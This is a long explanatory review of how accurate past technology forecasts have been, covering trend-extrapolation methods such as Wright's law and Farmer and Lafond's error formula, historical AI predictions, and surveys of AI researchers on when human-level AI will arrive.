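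In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) says that Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that responsible opinion considered each innovation very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the hundred innovations to happen, or only that they thought 90–95 of them were likely. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" developments. Kahn and Wiener described those as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", or probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so the main hundred should all have been above 83%.

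If the forecasters had put 90% on every item and 45 of the 100 had come true, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by putting 50% on every item. A reader in 1967 could have learned something from the list about which technologies to watch, but would have been wrong to share the forecasters' confidence.

### Larger retrospective studies

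Other researchers have gathered predictions from many forecasters, which avoids judging a whole field by one famous book. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Forecasters' general technical expertise was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was not related at all. Forecasters were also significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than at predicting the technology itself.

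*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau et al., 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were associated with its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Co-author Carie Mullins had described the underlying work in a 2012 report for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that in this work quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did, and that Mullins warned against forecasts without dates, measures or testable events.

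The most favourable result comes from two US Army researchers, Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments of how far the predictions had come true.

| Study | Predictions | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Share correct |
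|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions from 1890–1940 | Various | Fulfilled or on the way to it | Under half |
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology events | 1–10 | Happened close to the stated year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology events | 11 or more | Happened close to the stated year | 14% |
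| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | Existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Fye and colleagues defined "close" as within 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1970 for 1990 was correct if the event happened between 1984 and 1996, while one made in 1970 for 1975 had a margin of only a year and a half on either side. Long-range forecasters did much worse even though they had more room for error. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers because they were so rare.

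Kott and Perconti set no such window, so a technology that appeared 15 years early counted the same as one that appeared on time. They counted a technology as having arrived if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a qualified prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. They also removed statements too vague to assess, and treated "possible, if research goes well" as a plain prediction. These choices make their 76% hard to compare with the 14%, since technologies that engineers are already working on tend to arrive eventually.

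They also give two higher figures. The success rate is 81% if every prediction that was at least half true counts, and 89% if every prediction that pointed to a field with real advances and continuing investment counts, but the second standard would make the 1964 forecast of fusion power by 1986 a success. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), which they wrote for NATO's Defense College, summarises the record as "76% or better".

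Kott and Perconti's comparison between kinds of technology is more informative, because the same judges applied the same rule throughout. Predictions about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. This resembles Albright's result for computing. However, neither study counted the important technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, since failing to foresee a weapon can harm a country as much as expecting one that never arrives.

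### Scoring individual futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of predictions that had not been chosen with hindsight. As he describes in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he commissioned Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb left out the writers' fiction and searched 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction. It scored hundreds of predictions for accuracy and difficulty. Difficulty ranged from 1, for things people already generally knew, to 5, for prescient claims with no trend behind them.

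Asimov and Clarke were right in about half of their predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and Heinlein in about 35%. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were often detailed and not obvious. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were of things like the absence of time travel. Karnofsky judged the three together to be mediocre but not hopeless.

The programmer Dan Luu came to a much harsher conclusion. Working from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, he rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku's 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon's 10%. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. For contrast, he also scored people he remembered as good predictors, including the programmer Steve Yegge (50%) and the economist Bryan Caplan (100%), though he acknowledges that choosing them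 from memory introduces bias.

Luu thinks the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to everything and never seriously examined their past mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil started from too high a figure and then assumed it would rise. The better forecasters knew their subjects in depth. Luu's conclusions partly agree with Tetlock's findings about hedgehogs and foxes, though Tetlock's specialists gained little from their knowledge.

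### Why the scorers disagree

Scorers disagree most about Kurzweil. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two out. Luu scored the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. The two counts may not cover exactly the same statements. Forgiving small errors in timing cannot explain the gap, because Diamandis's figure is still 78% without those 12 predictions. Most of the gap must come from how literally each scorer read the predictions. Karnofsky looked at two other assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts and places him between "mediocre" and "fine", because the forecasts were too aggressive overall but included some notable hits.

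Scorers also disagree because they start with different predictions. Caplan's perfect record came largely from betting against other people's rash forecasts, and anyone can raise their hit rate by making safer predictions. Arb's difficulty scale was meant to correct for this, but it requires judgement too. Arb at first placed one of Clarke's predictions in the hardest group and later moved it to an easier one, but Karnofsky still thinks it belonged in the hardest group.

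A hit rate thus depends on the forecaster's skill, the difficulty of the subject and the leniency of the judge. Because these are hard to separate, comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies. It is reasonable to conclude from this literature that computing was easier to forecast than transport and that longer-range forecasts were less accurate, but not that military forecasters are five times as accurate as other people.

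### Muehlhauser's objections

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, Muehlhauser concluded that it is difficult to learn much from past forecasting exercises. Some of his reasons apply better than others to the predictions above.

Vague wording is a serious problem in scoring these predictions. Nobody can say whether the 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts came true by 1975 without first choosing a level of accuracy. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. Wording also affected the predicted dates. When Gordon and Helmer first asked about intelligent machines, at least a quarter of the answers were "never". After they changed the question to ask when a machine would score above 150 on an IQ test, and explained that "comprehending" the test just meant answering its printed questions, the median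 answer came down to 1990. But plenty of predictions are clear enough to score, such as the prediction of a Moon base in 1984, which was clearly wrong.

Missing data is less of a problem for judging forecasts of technology than forecasts of statistics. One of the military predictions that Kott and Perconti studied was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets, and the real performance of such weapons may be secret. They had their assessors rely on public information even when the assessors knew more, and found this a minor handicap apart from a few cases that they dropped. For statistics, Muehlhauser mentions a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The available sources disagreed about the actual number, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

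Muehlhauser also complains that forecasters rarely state their confidence, and he has to reconstruct at length what Kahn and Wiener meant by "90–95 per cent". The Delphi study is a partial exception. Its median dates are for the year by which panelists gave an event a 50% chance, and three panels also gave the year by which they were 90% sure, which was typically 1.8 times as far away. The median for fusion power was 1986, 22 years ahead, so if the typical ratio applied, the panel was 90% sure that fusion power would arrive by about 2004. Someone could check the whole study for calibration in this way, but Bauman's review only lists successes and failures.

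The lack of a baseline is probably the most damaging objection. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts, but companies were already buying computers in 1967, and nobody polled ordinary engineers to see whether they expected the same. Fye et al. and Mullins did compare their forecasts with random guessing, but Muehlhauser finds these comparisons unconvincing. Kott and Perconti describe a rare case where the results expected from chance are easy to calculate. In 1981 a group of forecasters considered 18 developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. Thirteen predictions were right. Coin flips would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, but an interested layperson might have known it too.

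Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since the organisers of even the most prominent studies seem never to have checked the results. Fye and colleagues found quantitative forecasts more accurate, but nobody assigned the methods at random. People use quantitative methods where they have good data, and those may be the easier questions. Open Philanthropy later commissioned Mullins to study long-range forecasts specifically, but the resulting 2018 study scored every forecast as if it named the year in which something would first happen. A person who said in 1970 that a technology would be in use in 2000 could therefore be marked wrong because it came into use in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

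It is unclear how relevant these track records are to AGI forecasts. One of the military forecasts was that tanks would fire laser-guided rounds. Air forces had used laser-guided bombs for decades, so engineers could see what remained to be done, which nobody can do for AGI. Karnofsky is more hopeful. He argues that Asimov was guessing casually, while people who forecast transformative AI have surveys of researchers, long reports and training in calibration, so they should do better. He also thinks that even a 50% hit rate on hard questions would be enough to take their claims seriously. His point about the hit rate is fair, but the claim that they should do better is doubtful. Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, and their 45% hit rate was no better than the rate Arb gave Asimov, although the scoring differed.

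### Which long-range questions are predictable

Even granting all of these objections, one can argue that some long-range questions are plainly predictable. Muehlhauser's own examples of precise forecasts include two good ones. A 1980 forecast put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. It was actually about 6.1 billion, so the forecast overstated the growth by roughly a tenth. A 1972 forecast had atmospheric carbon dioxide rising from 327 parts per million to 380 by 2000. It reached about 370, so the forecast overstated the rise by about a quarter. Both forecasts would be wrong if scored only as hits or misses, but either would have been useful to a planner.

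These quantities are predictable because they change slowly and for known reasons. By 1980, most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born. Carbon dioxide accumulates, and the power stations that emit it last for decades. By contrast, Muehlhauser doubts that anyone can predict better than chance which party will hold a majority two elections from now, even though that is much less than 20 years away.

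Whether long-range forecasting is feasible therefore depends on what is being forecast, even within AI. Forecasts of the computing power available in five years resemble the computing forecasts that Kahn and Wiener got right, at least while the trend continues. Forecasts of when a machine will first acquire some mental ability are more like those of fusion power in 1964, when experts could agree that it was coming, and even on roughly when, and still be wrong by decades. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and growth are of the kind that Wise found least accurate.

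## Extrapolating technology trends

Researchers have tested trend extrapolation on the past costs of dozens of technologies, so they have a fair idea of how wrong such forecasts usually are. But these tests measured how well it predicts costs, and most people who ask about AI want to know when a machine will be able to do a particular task.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed that computing power per dollar was growing exponentially, according to Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*. In its general form, *Moore's law* means that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. *Wright's law* dates from 1936, when the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of aeroplanes falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. If that percentage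 is 20% and the first aeroplane costs $100,000, the second costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the eighth about $51,000.

Under Moore's law, costs fall over time regardless of what anyone does. Under Wright's law, costs fall because manufacturers learn by producing. A government could therefore speed up progress by buying more of the product, and progress would stop if production stopped.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these laws and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. It used *hindcasting*, which means fitting each law to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and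 colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

The two laws nearly tied because production of most technologies grew roughly exponentially. If total output doubles every two years and cost falls 10% a year, cost falls 19% with each doubling. Both laws then give the same forecast, so the data can't show whether time or production drives progress. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law misses by a lot, the other usually misses in the same direction by a similar amount. Wright's law had an advantage in the hindcasts because it was given the actual output, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

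Even forecasts based on good laws had wide margins of error. Nagy and colleagues applied Moore's law to data ending in 2009 and projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

### How far off a trend forecast is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such margins should grow. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*, which means that each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

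log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + shock

The shocks do not fade. If expensive materials raise the price of solar modules this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price.

Let K be the yearly volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the shocks. Over *t* years, *t* shocks accumulate, which adds K²*t* to the variance of the forecast. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift. With *m* years of data, the estimate has a variance of K²/*m*, and any error in it repeats every year, which adds K²*t*²/*m*. The standard error of the log cost is the square root of the total:

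standard error = K × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data on solar module costs, which had a volatility of 0.15. The standard error of a ten-year forecast is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33), or 0.54. Since e^0.54 is about 1.7, the actual cost should be within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. At twenty years the factor is 2.3.

Dividing the error by the rate of progress converts it to years. Solar modules were getting about 10% cheaper a year, so an error of 0.54 in log cost equals about five years of progress. A price the trend predicts for 2023 could therefore easily arrive in 2018 or 2028.

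Farmer and Lafond then checked the formula by hindcasting 53 technologies, using only the five most recent yearly changes for each forecast. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew about as the formula predicts as the forecasts reached further ahead, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Shocks in consecutive years tended to go in the same direction, so they cancelled out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by adding one number to the formula, chosen to match the observed errors. The correction makes a noticeable difference for solar modules.

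| Forecast period | Simple formula: cost | Simple formula: date | Corrected formula: cost | Corrected formula: date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Factor of 1.7 | 5 years | Factor of 2.1 | 7 years |
| 20 years | Factor of 2.3 | 8–9 years | Factor of 3.2 | 11–12 years |

The correction matters even more for unlikely outcomes. With the corrected formula, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The simple formula would have given about 1%.

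Fast-moving technologies had more volatile costs, but the dates when they would reach a given cost were not much harder to forecast. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year, with a volatility of 0.83 and only 13 years of data. By the simple formula, a ten-year forecast of its cost would typically be wrong by a factor of about 35, but a forecast of when it would reach a given cost would be wrong by only about four years. For transistors, the errors are a factor of 2.4 and less than two years. Similarly, if a fast AI trend holds, a forecast based on it could be very wrong about how capable systems will be in a given year but only a few years off about when they will reach a given level.

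The results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster doesn't know whether a new technology will turn out like solar modules or like nuclear power. There was also some evidence that progress more than about 11 years ahead was slower than the trend implied, although few data series were long enough to test this. But forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond used more years of past data, up to 16. If growth rates had often changed permanently, the older data should have made the forecasts worse.

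### Experts against trend models

Trend models have also forecast energy costs better than experts have. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) tested both kinds of forecast against actual 2019 costs for nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cells, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. The expert forecasts came from structured surveys in which specialists gave ranges for future costs. The model forecasts came from applying versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to the data available in various past years.

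CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* reports that the models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both models and experts were too pessimistic about almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suspect that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, making costs fall faster than before.

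Expert forecasts can prove far off within a few years. The cost of wind power fell much faster after 2015 than experts surveyed that year had predicted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that when researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the forecasts of costs in 2050 were half as high as in the 2015 survey.

Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Experts are more consistently overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that actual values too often fall outside the ranges experts give. Meng and colleagues likewise found that experts' ranges for 2030 costs were generally narrower than the models' ranges.

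Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics than about how quickly its costs will fall. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed. The researchers then projected costs using the rates at which costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they checked this method on solar and wind power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

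The case for using models instead of experts is still limited. Meng and colleagues studied six related technologies in one period, over at most ten years. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that they warn against assuming models do better in general. Models also need a history of the technology they forecast, and AGI has none, unlike solar modules.

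### Thresholds and jumps

An accurate forecast of a trend may not answer the question people care about. Someone who correctly predicted the price of computing power in 2040 would still have to know how much of it human-level AI requires. Progress on one measure also may not matter until another improving measure crosses a threshold, as happened in transatlantic travel.

A forecaster who extended only the speed record for crossing the Atlantic would have missed its jumps in 1919 and 1957. Ships held the record until 1919, and the fastest liners had been improving gradually for about eighty years. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but until 1919 none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross without stopping. That year John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the record-holding liner. Both technologies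 had improved fairly steadily, but the record jumped because aeroplanes had become much faster than ships before they could fly far enough. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, argues that anyone watching rockets could have predicted the 1957 jump. An unpowered missile has to travel very fast to cross an ocean at all, so the first one to do so was bound to break the record by a wide margin.

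Grace was summarising a study by her research group, AI Impacts, which measured jumps by how many years of earlier progress they were worth. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years' progress in five and ended up 95 years ahead of schedule. The group examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps. The power of explosives relative to TNT had risen from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500.

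About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. This overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to have them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimated that about four technologies in a list of 50 would show such a jump, though its author thought that figure might be too high.

Even in the trends AI Impacts chose, the chance of a large jump was only about 0.1% a year, or about 2% over 20 years, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. A forecaster who ignores them will usually be right but will occasionally miss a very large change. Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in speed. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) reports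 that the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

Whether something counts as a jump can depend on which curve the forecaster draws. The steamship *Great Eastern*, of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships' past growth fitted a hyperbola better, a curve that rises ever faster and reaches infinity at a particular date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that. The hyperbola also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, whereas it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

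The two AI trends in the study were smooth. The rating of the best chess program never got more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a notable advance in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend based on two years of data. Two trends are not much evidence about AI, and smooth ratings can still have sudden consequences. A chess program that improves by the same amount each year will lose to the world champion for decades, then start to win within a few years.

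### The speed-up in AI since 2024

AI capabilities have no natural unit like dollars per watt, so researchers have constructed one. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of nearly 40 AI tests into a single score. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

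The scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* make it possible to work out what the change would have done to a forecast. In April 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored about 127, and in November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154. Someone who had extended the old trend in April 2024 would have expected a score of 154 in about August 2027. The forecast would have been 21 months late for an event only 19 months away. (The old rate is itself uncertain, since Epoch AI has little reliable data from before 2023.)

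Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the speed-up appeared in other measures. It appeared in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, and in an index of mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code. Companies had trained reasoning models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. But WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

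The researchers also fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, including a hyperbola, the shape that had implied infinitely large warships. They then tested how well each curve predicted the following months. For the three measures that sped up, a pair of straight lines worked best overall, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for ordinary models. But for any single measure, several other curves did about as well, and curves that give similar forecasts over six months can give very different ones for 2035.

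It's also unclear what "twice as fast" means on such a scale. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the index. This problem also affects METR's more recent estimate that progress at Anthropic has about doubled again, because the estimate draws partly on Anthropic's own version of the index, according to Globaia, a website that explains AI research. Comparing dates avoids part of the problem. If a forecast said a model would reach Gemini 3 Pro's score in 2027, that was too late a date regardless of how much ability a point represents.

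If the trend changed in 2024, including older data makes the estimated rate too low, but discarding it leaves only about two and a half years of data. If the index behaves like the technology costs that Farmer and Lafond studied, the variance of a five-year forecast from so little data is K² × (5 + 25/2.5), or 15K², and two-thirds of that comes from uncertainty about the underlying rate. Testing more models within those two and a half years would not help much, because under a random walk the estimated rate depends only on the first and last values.

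## What AI researchers have predicted since 1957

AI researchers have been predicting the date of human-level AI since the field's first years, and many of their dates have passed. A few prominent people made the early predictions in talks, books and interviews. Since 2016 there have also been repeated surveys of hundreds or thousands of researchers, with nearly the same questions each time.

### From Simon to Kurzweil

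In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, made four predictions for the next ten years on behalf of himself and his colleague Allen Newell. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also prove an important new mathematical theorem and compose music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

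Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

These statements are famous partly because they were so wrong, and most researchers of the time were more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Almost none expected a machine with adult human intelligence in under 20 years. The answers split roughly evenly between 20, 50 and more than 50 years. The 20-year forecast was clearly wrong, but 50 years from the survey was 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

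Later forecasters relied more on the growth of computing power. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that humanlike performance would take ten trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. He was right about the supercomputer, since Virginia Tech built one of about that speed for some $5 million in 2003, but nobody knew how to program it to perform like a human. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It had not arrived when the thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 date has not yet passed.

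Ray Kurzweil's best-known prediction is also still open. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes him as saying that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 machines would fool an average judge 30% of the time after five minutes. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, so Turing's date was about 25 years too early. Kurzweil's prediction has already come true if five minutes is enough, but his bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, which are a much harder test.

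### Is AI always twenty years away?

Famous quotations are a poor sample, so Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave some date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. If a forecaster dated only superintelligence or a partial form of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged, since the two kinds of prediction were about equally common in the collection.

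Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two popular explanations for bad AI forecasts. One is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had predicted AI within five years of their expected death. The other is that AI always seems about twenty years away, close enough to make a researcher's work sound important but too far off for anyone to check during the researcher's career. The data gave this some support. Of 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

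A cluster at twenty years does not prove that any particular forecast is wrong. A twenty-year forecast made in 2010 may turn out to be roughly right, even though the same forecast made in 1960 was wrong. The disagreement among experts is stronger evidence that their forecasts are unreliable. Armstrong and Sotala report that gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common. Two forecasts that far apart can't both be close to the true date, so many of the experts must have been far off, whatever that date turns out to be.

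Armstrong and Sotala's widely repeated conclusion that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' came from a spreadsheet error. When AI Impacts re-examined the data, it found that no column recorded whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for predictions that rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or a philosophical argument, so an AI researcher who had built a model would have counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

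When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, it found that people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, by about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and about sixty among the least optimistic. Futurists were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers, and everyone else was more pessimistic than AI researchers in general. People who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, so the AGI researchers' optimism doesn't show that they knew more.

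### The large surveys

People with striking views are probably more likely to publish predictions. A survey can avoid this problem if it reaches a broad group, but most early ones did not. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, two of them made up of people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI. The median answers gave even odds of human-level AI by some time in the 2040s, with superintelligence less than 30 years later.

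In 2016, Grace and her colleagues began surveying researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They added four more publication venues from 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The dates below are those by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being feasible, according to the pooled answers.

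| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Machines better at every task (HLMI) | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Inviting researchers from more venues does not explain the jump, because Grace and colleagues found that these researchers held much the same opinions as those from the original two venues.

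The low response rates are not unusual for surveys of this size. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys which suggests that about 10% is normal when more than 20,000 people are invited. To avoid attracting only people with strong opinions, the organisers described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as the future of AI progress, and they paid many respondents $50. One known bias would make the forecast dates slightly too late, because people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI sooner than others but were only 84% as likely as the average person to respond.

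The headline dates are calculated from three points per respondent, each pairing a year with a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted each person's three points with a gamma distribution, a curve that starts from zero today and can have a long tail of late dates. They then averaged everyone's curves and took the year at which the average reached 50%.

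Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. If someone says 10% within ten years, 20% within twenty and 40% within fifty, the date when the chance reaches 50% depends on the kind of curve the analyst picks. Averaging also hides disagreement. The pooled forecast from 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, but the figure would be the same if every respondent said 10% or if a fifth of them said 50% and the rest said zero.

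Opinions about takeoff changed much less than opinions about timelines. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. In 2016 the figures were 10% and 50%. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

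### How the wording changes the date

Half the respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled opinion would produce the same curve either way. In 2023, however, the 50% date was 2040 among respondents who named years and 2057 among those who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues assigned people to the two versions at random, so a difference of opinion between the groups can't explain the gap. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years, a little less than the 17-year gap in this survey.

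Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect, as the table shows. In 2016 respondents thought automating all occupations would take 2.7 times as long as HLMI, and in 2024 they thought it would take 4.1 times as long. The gap between the two milestones shrank from 75 years to 56 over the same period, but both expected dates also moved closer to the present, so the smaller gap doesn't show that researchers became more consistent.

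The order of the questions may also have contributed to this gap. Before asking when all occupations would be automated, Grace and colleagues asked respondents about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had them think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues did not put similar questions before the HLMI question, but they did tell respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold back science.

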